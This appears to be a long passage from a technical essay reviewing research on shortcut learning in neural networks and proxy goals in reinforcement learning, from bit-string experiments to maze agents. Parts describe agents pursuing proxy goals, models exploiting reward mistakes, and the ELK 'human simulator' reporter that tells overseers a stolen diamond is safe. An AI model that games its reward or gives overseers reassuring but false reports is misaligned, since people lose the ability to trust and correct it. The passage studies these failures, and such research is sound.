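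A network's starting weights also mattered. Qiu and colleagues also used images that pair a photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten digit. The vehicle sets the label, and the digit usually matches it. Networks pretrained on other images relied little on the digit throughout training, across a range of rates at which the digit matched the label. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed against land or water backgrounds, a network with random starting weights failed to learn the birds at all.

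In the bit-string experiments, the shortcut and the core feature depend on different bits, so learning the shortcut is not a step towards learning the core feature. The network learned the core feature alongside the shortcut. This supports the no-blocking premise, but it can't show whether learning a shortcut ever makes the intended behaviour easier to learn.

### How much a learned shortcut slows the rest

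The shortcut comes first in the parity version because its initial pull is much stronger. By the earlier formula, the pull is of order d^(−1.5) for the shortcut, a product of 4 bits, and d^(−4.5) for the core feature, a product of 10. An agreement rate *a* multiplies the shortcut's pull by 2*a* − 1, because cases where the two disagree pull the other way, and leaves the core feature's initial pull unchanged. With 20 input bits and 90 per cent agreement, the shortcut's pull is roughly 6,000 times stronger, ignoring constants. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a simplified model of training, in which the network learns the shortcut faster if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by the same kind of factor, exceeds the core feature's strength.

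As in the cow example, learning the shortcut then weakens the push towards the core feature, by a factor that depends only on the agreement rate *a*. The network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of *a*. The rules agree in a share *a* of the examples, where the residual error is 1 − *a*. The distinguishing cases make up the other 1 − *a*, and there the residual error is *a*. Both groups push towards the core feature because it always matches the label, and each contributes *a*(1 − *a*) when averaged over all examples.

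When the shortcut is useless, every label gets a probability of 0.5 and the total is ½ per example. The fraction of the push that remains is therefore:

[*a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)*a*] / ½ = 4*a*(1 − *a*)

Qiu and colleagues derived this factor for the gradient on the core feature's weights, assuming that one part of the network has learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs close to zero.

| Agreement rate | Push left after learning the shortcut | Slowdown | Push left once the core feature is strong |
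|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1× | 100% |
| 90% | 36% | 2.8× | 60% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 25× | 20% |
| 99.9% | 0.40% | 250× | 6.3% |

Under the formula, the push changes little near an agreement rate of 50 per cent, and 64 per cent of it remains at 80 per cent. This may partly explain why the measured delay was small up to that point. At exactly 100 per cent the push is zero, so it cannot drive even slow learning.

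The last column comes from a more general formula in the same paper, which compares the push with and without a shortcut for networks that are equally confident in the core feature. As that confidence grows, the fraction rises towards the square root of 4*a*(1 − *a*), so the slowdown is worst at the beginning, when the network has not yet learned the core feature.

Noise in SGD can hide a weaker push, but it should not slow learning much beyond what the table suggests, because the noise shrinks too. Nearly all the individual corrections are now tiny, and the variance of the noise falls by the same factor as the push, 4*a*(1 − *a*). At 99 per cent agreement and the same learning rate, 25 times as many steps therefore accumulate about as much noise as the shorter run would have.

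By a rough calculation, a more reliable shortcut increases the total number of examples a network needs, but not the number of distinguishing cases. Suppose a network needs a million examples to find the core feature when the shortcut is useless, so that half of them are distinguishing cases. If the shortcut instead agrees with the core feature 99 per cent of the time, the network needs about 25 million examples, of which 250,000 are distinguishing cases. At 99.9 per cent agreement it needs about 250 million, again with 250,000 distinguishing cases. Most of the extra training would therefore be on examples where the shortcut works, and a developer who can find or create cases where it fails could avoid much of the delay.

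The calculation assumes fresh examples and a network with spare capacity. Qiu and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a neuron that has specialised in the shortcut receives no gradient towards the core feature's bits. These neurons take up part of the network, so a very small network might never learn the core feature.

### Two staircases at once

In the staircase version, the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. The 14-step core feature is more complex overall than the 7-step shortcut, but the first step of each is a single bit.

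The strength of the early signals can be calculated exactly. Each term of the 14-step staircase has a correlation of about 0.21 with the label. Each term of the 7-step staircase has a correlation of 0.31 with the shortcut's output, and therefore 0.25 with the label when the agreement rate is 90 per cent. The shortcut's signal is only about 20 per cent stronger, compared with thousands of times stronger in the parity version, so the network can begin to learn the core feature before the shortcut has removed much of the residual error.

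This part of the experiment gives the staircase reply its strongest support. It also exposes a weakness in the pessimist's second step, that networks learn simpler things before more complex ones. The network learned the lower terms of each staircase before the higher ones. But it started on the more complex behaviour before finishing the simpler one, because the complex behaviour had easy parts of its own. The order of learning depends on how hard the next step is, and a behaviour's total complexity can be a poor measure of that.

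Simultaneous learning is a problem for some methods of removing shortcuts, because they rely on a stage when the network has learned only the shortcut. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first network briefly, treats its mistakes as likely distinguishing cases, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. This kind of method identified the distinguishing cases well in the parity version.

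It did much worse on a staircase dataset with a 10-step shortcut, a 14-step core feature and 60,000 examples. Qiu and colleagues compared the cases that such methods selected with the true distinguishing cases. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of cases in both sets by the number in at least one. The score stayed below 0.5, and giving the selected cases extra weight did not improve accuracy on the group where the network did worst. The structure that helps a network learn the intended behaviour early can therefore make its shortcuts harder to detect from its mistakes.

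### When failures become vanishingly rare

The slowdown formula assumes that the network is already divided between the two rules. LaBonte and Muthukumar followed the whole course of training for their simpler problem, where the label indicates whether two bits differ and a third bit is the shortcut. Both layers train together, as they do in practice. In this newer paper, λ is the share of cases where the two rules disagree, so a λ of 0.1 means 90 per cent agreement. Qiu and colleagues use λ for the agreement rate.

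By the end of a very short first phase of training, every neuron's weight on the shortcut bit has the same sign as its output weight. For example, a neuron with a positive output weight helps the network use the shortcut if it responds more strongly when the shortcut bit is +1, so its weight on that bit should also be positive. If that weight starts out negative, SGD quickly pushes it through zero.

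The weights on the shortcut bit then grow exponentially. The weights for the two-bit rule are not yet suppressed and can grow at a similar exponential rate, but their initial boost is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input bits (a factor of 100 for 10,000 bits). The shortcut therefore dominates before the two-bit rule has grown noticeably, and the network's answer matches the shortcut bit on almost every input.

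The blocking happens in the final phase, which takes up most of the training run. By then, the network is about equally confident on cases where the shortcut works and cases where it fails. As that confidence grows, the corrections from the cases where the shortcut works shrink exponentially, and the two-bit rule almost stops growing.

The shortcut's weights grow in proportion to *a* − *p*, where *a* is the agreement rate and *p* is the probability that the network gives to the shortcut's answer. They keep growing as long as *p* is below *a*. The theorem requires the share of distinguishing cases to shrink faster than 1/log d because this keeps *p* from catching up with *a* during the run. Only the final phase needs this condition.

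The condition is hard to translate into a percentage. With natural logarithms, 1/log d is about 0.14 for 1,000 input bits and 0.07 for a million, but the theorem describes a trend as d grows and does not give the agreement rate at which a network of a given size fails.

If the agreement rate stays fixed below 100 per cent, *p* eventually reaches that rate. The shortcut's weights then stop growing and may start to shrink, while the distinguishing cases still produce large errors. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this with 100 input bits, 10 neurons and batches of 5,000 examples. When the shortcut failed often enough, several neurons began learning the two-bit rule at around step 500. The shortcut's weights rose and then fell, but did not disappear. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both kinds of case perfectly.

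The evidence for recovery is preliminary. It consists of these simulations and the one-neuron model that gave the earlier delays of 370, 1,700 and 11,400 steps. Those delays grow about 31-fold as the agreement rate rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, whereas the formula 4*a*(1 − *a*) implies a 90-fold increase. In the one-neuron model, learning the shortcut enlarges the neuron's output weight, which speeds up its learning of the two-bit rule. The simulated networks learned the rule mostly in neurons that had little weight on the shortcut, so the one-neuron model may overestimate this speed-up.

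The two papers are compatible. The theorem covers a training run about as long as the network would need without a shortcut, while the network that recovered at 99 per cent agreement trained on as many fresh examples as it needed. A developer who stopped training at the usual time could easily mistake a 25-fold delay for a permanent failure.

### Whether noise in training helps

Batch size might also affect how easily a network stops relying on a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that small random batches favour the core feature, while full-batch training, which uses the whole training set for every update, favours the shortcut.

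They model training as a game in which each example is a player with two possible strategies: mainly strengthening the part of the network that computes the core feature, or the part that computes the shortcut. A strategy gains players when it reduces their loss more than the alternative, and players occasionally switch at random. In full-batch training, a player who favours the core feature always faces the average of the whole population. Small batches sometimes group several such players together, and there they can do better. In the long run, as random switching becomes very rare, the model predicts that every player adopts the shortcut strategy under full-batch training and the core strategy under small batches.

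This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The model starts after the network has formed separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, so it doesn't cover how a network first finds a difficult core feature. It allows only two strategies and fixes how strongly each affects the two parts. The small-batch theorem also assumes conditions under which the core strategy has a higher payoff when all players use it. The full-batch theorem's statement also doesn't match its proof. The statement limits how far the core part can be ahead of the shortcut part, but the proof relies on a limit in the other direction.

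If a network learns a great deal about the shortcut early on, Li and colleagues expect this to be very difficult to reverse, even if the core strategy would work better.

The experiment trained a network to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The digits were coloured red or green, and the colour matched the answer in 90 per cent of images. Full-batch training reached 97.10 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 98.06 per cent for training with batches of 128. The new images came from the same distribution as the training images, so these figures don't directly measure accuracy on images where the colour is misleading.

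They do set a lower limit on accuracy in the distinguishing cases. Even if every error fell on one of these cases, the full-batch network would have got about 71 per cent of them right, and the small-batch network about 81 per cent. A network that relied on colour alone would have got them all wrong. Batch noise may therefore help somewhat, but the full-batch network also learned much of the intended distinction, which one would not expect from the model's long-run prediction.

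### The shortcut remains in the network

A network that has learned the core feature can still contain the shortcut. At high agreement rates, Qiu and colleagues could still decode the shortcut from the network long after its answers began to match the core feature, even when they penalized large weights. But at an agreement rate of about 60 per cent, the shortcut faded as the network learned the core feature.

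The weights showed that some neurons learned the shortcut's bits early and stayed focused on them, while others were mostly unrelated to the shortcut at first and gradually picked up the core feature. The researchers found the same division in a four-layer network. In a network trained on Waterbirds, a retrained last layer made significant use of 135 neurons to identify the birds and 72 to identify the background. Only 6 neurons were used for both. Li and colleagues found a similar split in their coloured-digit network, where three neurons represented the digits and one represented the colour.

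A simplified version of the loss shows why training leaves the shortcut in place. Let *c* be the strength of the core feature in the network's output and *s* the strength of the shortcut, both in log-odds, the scale on which evidence adds. The evidence for the correct label is *c* + *s* when the two rules agree and *c* − *s* when they disagree. When *c* is zero, the loss is lowest at *s* = log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is about 4.6 when the rules agree on 99 per cent of examples (*a* = 0.99).

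As *c* grows, the best value of *s* falls only towards half its original value, or about 2.3. This limit comes from minimising Qiu and colleagues' loss formula for ever larger values of *c*, although they write that *s* would fall to zero. A moderate shortcut remains worthwhile because it makes the network slightly more confident in the 99 per cent of cases where the rules agree, though somewhat less confident in the other 1 per cent. Every answer is still correct as long as *c* is larger than *s*.

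The lower steps of a staircase keep their coefficients because they are part of the finished function. A shortcut that shares nothing with the core feature should instead end up with a coefficient of zero, but ordinary training can leave the coefficient well above zero.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data reduces the problem. In balanced data the shortcut is right only half the time, so its best strength is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The core feature still predicts every label, and the network already represents it, so retraining only has to change how much weight the last layer gives each group of neurons. Qiu and colleagues measured the average last-layer weights before and after retraining.

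| Last layer | Parity: core neurons | Parity: shortcut neurons | Staircase: core neurons | Staircase: shortcut neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the original mix of cases | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The original mix of cases also helped when the researchers combined it with a heavy penalty on the weights, which made the last layer rely more on the most useful neurons. A small amount of balanced data produced most of the improvement. The gain was largest early in training, when the network had begun to represent the core feature but its answers still depended mainly on the shortcut.

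Retraining the last layer can't add a core feature that the earlier layers haven't learned. On the harder staircase dataset, it raised the core correlation from 0.56 to 0.62, while a network trained on balanced data from the start reached 0.76. The developer also needs enough correctly labelled distinguishing cases to balance the data, and usually has to know what the shortcut is to find them.

A retained shortcut can affect behaviour when the evidence for the core feature is unusually weak. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cows by their shape but still gives ground colour a strength of 2.3. A clear photograph of a cow on a beach might provide 10 units of evidence for "cow", which outweighs the 2.3 units that the sand provides for "camel". If fog hides most of the cow and reduces the evidence from its shape to 2, the network answers "camel". A test that used only clear photographs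 would miss this failure, even if it included many cows on beaches.

Later training could also bring the shortcut back. Retraining the last layer leaves the neurons that detect the shortcut intact, so a network trained on new data where the shortcut works well would only have to increase the weight on those neurons, not learn the shortcut again. Qiu and colleagues did not test this, but last-layer retraining easily reduces a network's reliance on a shortcut, which suggests that further training could restore that reliance just as easily.

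## Proxy goals and intended goals in reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, a photograph of a cow on a beach comes with the label "cow", which corrects the network even if it would never have given that answer. A system trained by reinforcement learning gets only a score for what it did. The score doesn't show what would have worked better, so the system has to try a better behaviour before training can reinforce it.

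### Learning only from what the system tries

Most of the reinforcement learning discussed here uses policy-gradient methods. The simplest, REINFORCE, runs the current policy many times and makes the actions in each attempt more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed them. An attempt that earns no reward does not change the policy. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that a model that fails every attempt therefore does not change.

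GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, whether zero or full marks, the problem provides no training signal.

A policy with two options illustrates the size of this effect. It chooses the intended behaviour, worth 1 point, with probability p, and otherwise takes a shortcut worth 0. Policy gradient raises the log-odds of the intended behaviour at a rate of p(1 − p), whereas supervised learning with the correct label would raise them at a rate of 1 − p, so the reward gives a much weaker correction than the label when p is small. Starting from p = 0.001, supervised learning reaches p = 0.5 after about 8 units of training, and policy gradient after about 1,000. If the policy made eight attempts per problem at p = 0.001, more than 99 per cent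 of these groups of attempts would contain no success.

The steps premise is harder to satisfy in reinforcement learning because each step towards the intended behaviour has to raise the score, and the current policy also has to take that step occasionally. Shortcuts can also block learning in a new way: once a policy strongly favours a shortcut, it rarely samples other actions. Designers often counteract this with an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping choices random.

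Slow learning of this kind differs from a trap, where every small change makes the score worse. Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, looked for traps in tasks where a model multiplies a sequence of abstract elements. The model writes one intermediate result per element, and only the final result earns a reward. For simple policies that use a separate lookup table at each step, they proved that there are no traps when the inputs are independent. Training still stalled on flat stretches, where no small change affects the reward. Strong entropy bonuses and random resets of parts of the policy often fixed this. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, failed with weak or moderate bonuses but often learned the task perfectly with a strong bonus and a curriculum.

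This supports the no-blocking premise, but it has the same limitation as the staircase theorems. Shortcuts depend on correlated inputs, and Rubin and Ringel did find traps when they made the inputs correlated.

### The corner before the cheese

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* provides a clear example, in a small game, of training that moves past a simple policy. A network controls a mouse on an open 11 by 11 grid. The mouse earns a reward for reaching some cheese, and the reward shrinks with every step. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random cell in the rest. In the settings for the paper's main example, it is in the corner about 40 per cent of the time, although a caption puts the figure at about a third.

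The policy went through three phases:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

The policy stayed nearly constant within each phase and changed quickly between them. At each change, the policy's complexity rose and its regret, the gap between its expected reward and the best possible one, fell sharply. The researchers measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, which roughly describes how precisely the weights must be set for the policy to keep performing as it does. Over 25 runs, the mean coefficient was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The researchers had chosen the settings for these runs because those settings most often produced both transitions.

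The second phase is a weak shortcut. When the cheese is in a random cell, the mouse can reach it by moving only up or left in 29 per cent of the possible placements. A mouse that always heads for the corner would therefore reach the cheese in a little under 60 per cent of all episodes. The signal premise holds comfortably here, as it did in version A of the toy example.

The second phase is less clearly a step towards the third. When the reward shrank more slowly with time and the cheese was in a random cell in 60 or 70 per cent of episodes, training went directly from the first phase to the third, so the corner-seeking second phase isn't necessary. The third phase still looks like a refinement of the second, because the mouse already responds in the second phase to cheese that is above and to the left, and the final policy keeps those moves and adds moves down and right. But the experiments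 don't show whether the second phase speeds up learning when it occurs.

The paper's theory predicts how long a simple policy should persist. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible policies and updates it after each attempt. After n attempts, the learner prefers the policy with the lowest value of

n × regret + complexity × log n

A simple policy can therefore beat a better but more complex one at first. It loses its lead when n/log n exceeds the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. For the measured complexities of 126 and 329, the switch happens after about 20,000 attempts if the regret difference is 0.1, about 250,000 if it is 0.01, and about 3 million if it is 0.001. If the two policies have equal regret, the switch never happens.

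The difference in regret depends on how often the simple policy fails in training and how much reward the agent loses each time. If those failures become ten times rarer, the switch therefore takes roughly twelve times as long, a slowdown broadly similar to the one in supervised learning. The paper also suggests that an agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources in all of them, because one general habit could be simpler than many tailored policies. The formula allows this, but the mouse experiments don't test it.

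Nobody has yet shown how closely SGD follows the Bayesian learner. The theory also largely avoids the problem of exploration by assuming that the policies that collected the data give some probability to every action the better policy might take. A mouse that almost always moves up or left will rarely discover what happens when it moves right, so real training could stall for much longer than the formula predicts.

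### How often the proxy has to fail

The cheese was away from the corner in most of those episodes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such episodes are rare. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, instead of the true goal, such as reaching the cheese. A level, meaning a maze layout, is distinguishing if a policy can be perfect for the proxy goal and still fall short on the true goal by more than some amount C.

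The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training ends with a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. A policy that pursues the proxy only in distinguishing levels loses at most 1 point in each of them and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. If 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, the average loss is at most 0.01, so training with a tolerance of 0.02 could end with such a policy.

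The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is. More training can rule it out, because a policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level has an average loss above αC and is no longer acceptable once ε falls below αC.

The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, an objective under which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest and the agent learns to keep that regret low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the best possible under this objective falls at most ε short of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were originally. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An adversary that chose levels with low rewards could fill the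 training set with unsolvable mazes. Regret in an unsolvable maze is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and measured performance only on distinguishing levels.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
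|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training failed when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods succeeded. The change from proxy to true goal was gradual. With more distinguishing levels or a better method, the mouse found the cheese in more parts of the maze.

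In supervised learning, the small network of Qiu and colleagues eventually learned the intended rule even though the shortcut worked in 99 per cent of cases. Ordinary training in Cheese in the Corner may have failed when the shortcut worked equally often partly because it stopped too soon. Much longer training slightly lowered the threshold in Cheese on a Dish. But exploration probably matters too. If 1 level in 100 is distinguishing, and a corner-seeking mouse stumbles on the cheese in 1 of 20 attempts at such a level, it finds something better than the corner in only 1 attempt in 2,000.

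The regret-based methods improve these odds by storing high-regret levels and training on them repeatedly. One method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to them. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best reward for each level, it avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels they tested above zero. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could succeed even if the original training levels had no distinguishing ones.

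In most applications, nobody knows the best possible reward on a level. A practical substitute is the highest reward the agent has earned on that level, which depends on what the agent has tried. In Keys and Chests, high rewards in distinguishing levels were hard to find by chance, so this estimate was too low and the adversary overlooked levels it should have chosen. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

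All these results depend on the reward being correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and add that in practice the reward may be wrong in these unusual levels. An adversary can find levels where the agent scores badly, but it can't detect a level where the evaluator wrongly gives full reward for reaching the corner.

### Spreading out the difficulty

The exploration problem is often severe for language models because a long answer can go wrong in many places. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a model rewrote search queries in groups of eight attempts per query. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all eight attempts failed in 18 per cent of the groups, so the model learned nothing from them. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a model that had to learn to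 reason in Japanese. An average of 58 per cent of its training batches had no differences in reward when it started without supervised examples, but the figure stayed below 7 per cent when it started with them.

Easier problems can also supply the missing signal. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a small transformer that has to carry out L instructions in order. It can already execute each instruction but has to learn which one comes next, and it earns a reward only if the final result is correct. If Δ is roughly its chance of getting one step right, its chance of success is about Δ^L, and the push to improve is proportional to

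Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

With Δ = 0.5, the factor Δ^L is about 0.03 for a 5-step problem and less than a ten-trillionth for a 45-step one. With Δ = 0.9, the values are about 0.59 and 0.009. Practice on short problems raises Δ until the long ones become learnable. Once Δ is close to 1, the second factor shrinks and the model no longer learns much from the short problems.

For problems of five or more steps, this expression is largest when the model succeeds on about 37 to 40 per cent of attempts. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) uses a different analysis and puts the best success rate at about 50 per cent. Both figures are consistent with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning helps most on moderately hard problems.

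Huang and colleagues proved that training on a mixture of problem lengths works well if each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before. The model then starts to make progress on the next length while the current one still provides a signal. If the gaps are too wide, training goes through long plateaus. This resembles the leap in supervised learning, with missing difficulty levels in place of missing monomials. In their small-scale experiments, training on 45-step problems alone made no progress, but with a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps, the model progressed from one length to the next. With only 5 and 35 steps, reward on the longer problems stayed near zero.

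Language models trained to multiply whole numbers showed the same pattern. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with over 90 per cent accuracy within 100 steps. Trained only on five-digit numbers, it got none right in 1,000 steps. When the training set included every length from 3 to 9 digits, it learned successively longer multiplications. When the set included only lengths of 3, 6 and 9 digits, progress stalled and accuracy on the longest multiplications stayed at zero.

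Designers can also adjust the difficulty during training. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Whenever the model solves at least 90 per cent of the hardest problems in use, the program adds a harder level. When the researchers trained a model on sorting or multiplication with only the easiest problems, it mastered them and stopped learning. With a very wide fixed range of difficulty, most problems were too easy or too hard to be useful.

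A model that had stopped improving on its original data gained an average of 3.37 percentage points across six benchmarks when trained on all 400 programs. More of the original training added only 0.49 points, with over three times the computing power. That comparison changed the tasks as well as their difficulty, but in a separate test on the same 256 programs, adjusting the difficulty consistently did better than using a fixed range. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes using the 400-task version as one stage in training a reasoning model.

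### When partial credit helps

Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial credit on puzzles in which a model writes a small factory program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The programming language was new, so the model could not have seen solutions. At the start, the model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

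Training made no progress when the model was rewarded only for programs that passed every test. Rewarding it for the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. Sun and colleagues then continued training that model with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of its programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the final model could solve every test puzzle within a limited number of attempts.

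Partial credit brought the model only close enough to the solution to find a correct program occasionally. The switch also mattered, because programs that passed most but not all of the tests then stopped earning any reward.

Easier puzzles worked as a substitute only if they had the right structure. Practice recognising colour patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, which involved finding a given sequence of colours, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not. On a harder type of puzzle, the model never produced a fully correct program, even with partial credit.

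Other results are mixed. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had to produce a particular string that it initially wrote about 0.5 per cent of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward failed, while a reward for getting closer to the string raised the success rate to nearly 50 per cent. On a reasoning task, rewards for each correct step raised the success rate to over 90 per cent. But *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports no detectable gain from partial credit, whether for correct intermediate steps or for partly correct outputs. The test of intermediate credit used a single run, but the result suggests that an all-or-nothing reward is not always what holds training back.

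### From gridworlds to language models

The experiments on difficulty and partial credit mostly concern ability, whereas the maze games concern goals. A nine-digit multiplication is harder than a three-digit one, but the check accepts only the correct product in both cases. The harder problem therefore doesn't distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one, and a model that learns to solve it isn't moving from one to the other. Huang and colleagues also assume in their theory that wrong sequences of steps almost never lead to the right answer, which largely rules out shortcuts.

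A closer equivalent of the cheese game would be a set of correctly rewarded problems where a proxy goal works on the easy ones but fails on some of the harder ones. For example, a developer could reward a model for repairing software and design the tests so that copying the expected output passes only the simple ones. Making every problem longer would not help if the model could still pass by copying.

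Language models also start reinforcement learning with more behaviours already available. A mouse with random weights has no habit of looking for cheese, while a pretrained model can already produce honest answers, flattering ones and many others. It may therefore try the intended behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. But it will also try the proxies more often, including some that exploit mistakes in the reward in ways a less capable system would never have found.

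Minimax regret is harder to apply outside mazes. In each maze, a program can calculate the exact regret from the shortest route to the cheese. Nobody can calculate the best possible score for medical advice or an essay, and the best score so far may come from an answer that merely impressed the raters.

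## Shortcuts that never fail in training

The regret-based methods in the maze games need at least one level, original or edited, where heading for the corner earns less than finding the cheese. Without such a level, both policies score the same on every level and the signal premise fails, as in version C of the toy example. The outcome then depends on which of the equally good fits the training method tends to produce.

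### Two reporters with the same training loss

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) builds an alignment problem around such a tie. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

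The reporter trains only on cases so simple that people are confident of the answer. Two kinds of reporter get all of these cases right. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the forecast video would conclude, and reports that. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

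This is a more precise version of Christiano's choice between answering honestly and predicting human answers. Both reporters have the same training loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find.

Developers could try to break the tie with harder cases. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, stage a break-in that would fool an onlooker, and label the result. If this person exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, an onlooker may miss it, and a reporter that imitates the onlooker would then get the case wrong. A reporter that imitates a more careful person, who checks all hundred, would get it right but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

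The alternative is to change which reporters training tends to produce. One proposal penalises complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs to locate human concepts in the predictor, so the penalty seems to favour the translator, which is the honest reporter.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human model stays the same size as the AI grows, but the translation can keep growing. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, a short rule can count the people in a room. The rule gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields. At some point the direct translator becomes more complex than the human simulator, and the penalty favours the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is not realistic, but note that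 existing networks already look complex enough to make translation long.

A penalty on computing time has a similar problem. The human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning on each question, while the direct translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. This advantage disappears if the human reasoning needed for the training questions takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues considered this approach more promising, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

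These counterexamples show only that such failures are possible. Under the rules Christiano and colleagues set themselves, a proposal fails if anyone can describe a coherent case where it produces the wrong reporter, however improbable the case. The same standard applied to the contest that followed, which drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

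Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos match. But a human simulator could earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, it is still simpler and faster with this trick added. Several of the contest's other counterexamples also depend on simulation being simpler and faster than translation.

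### The preference for low degree

Nobody can yet measure the resources a direct translator would need, but with functions of bits, researchers can test which function a network learns when several fit the training data perfectly. In their 2024 paper, Abbe and colleagues withheld some combinations of bits from training, trained networks until almost no error remained on the other combinations, and then examined what the networks computed on the withheld ones.

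They predicted that networks would learn the min-degree interpolator. Among the functions that fit the training data, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the highest-degree monomials. Ties are broken by comparing the same sum at the next degree down.

Consider the majority vote of three people, ½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3, where +1 is a yes and −1 a no. Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in training. At least one of (1 − x1) and (1 − x2) is then zero in every training case, so their product is zero as well. Every function of the three votes that fits the training data can therefore be written as

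majority(x1, x2, x3) + (1 − x1)(1 − x2)(α + βx3)

for some numbers α and β. Multiplying this out gives x1x2x3 a coefficient of β − ½, so the weight at degree 3 disappears when β = ½. At degree 2, x1x2 has the coefficient α, while x1x3 and x2x3 each have −β. Since β is already settled, the degree-2 weight is smallest when α = 0. The min-degree interpolator is therefore

½x1 + ½x2 + x3 − ½x1x3 − ½x2x3

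| Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Majority | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| both yes | yes or no | +1 | +1 |
| one yes, one no | yes | +1 | +1 |
| one yes, one no | no | −1 | −1 |
| both no (withheld) | yes | −1 | +1 |
| both no (withheld) | no | −1 | −3 |

If voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, the learned rule passes a motion that the majority rejected. The learned rule has a lower degree than the majority vote, but the majority vote is simpler in that it treats all three voters alike.

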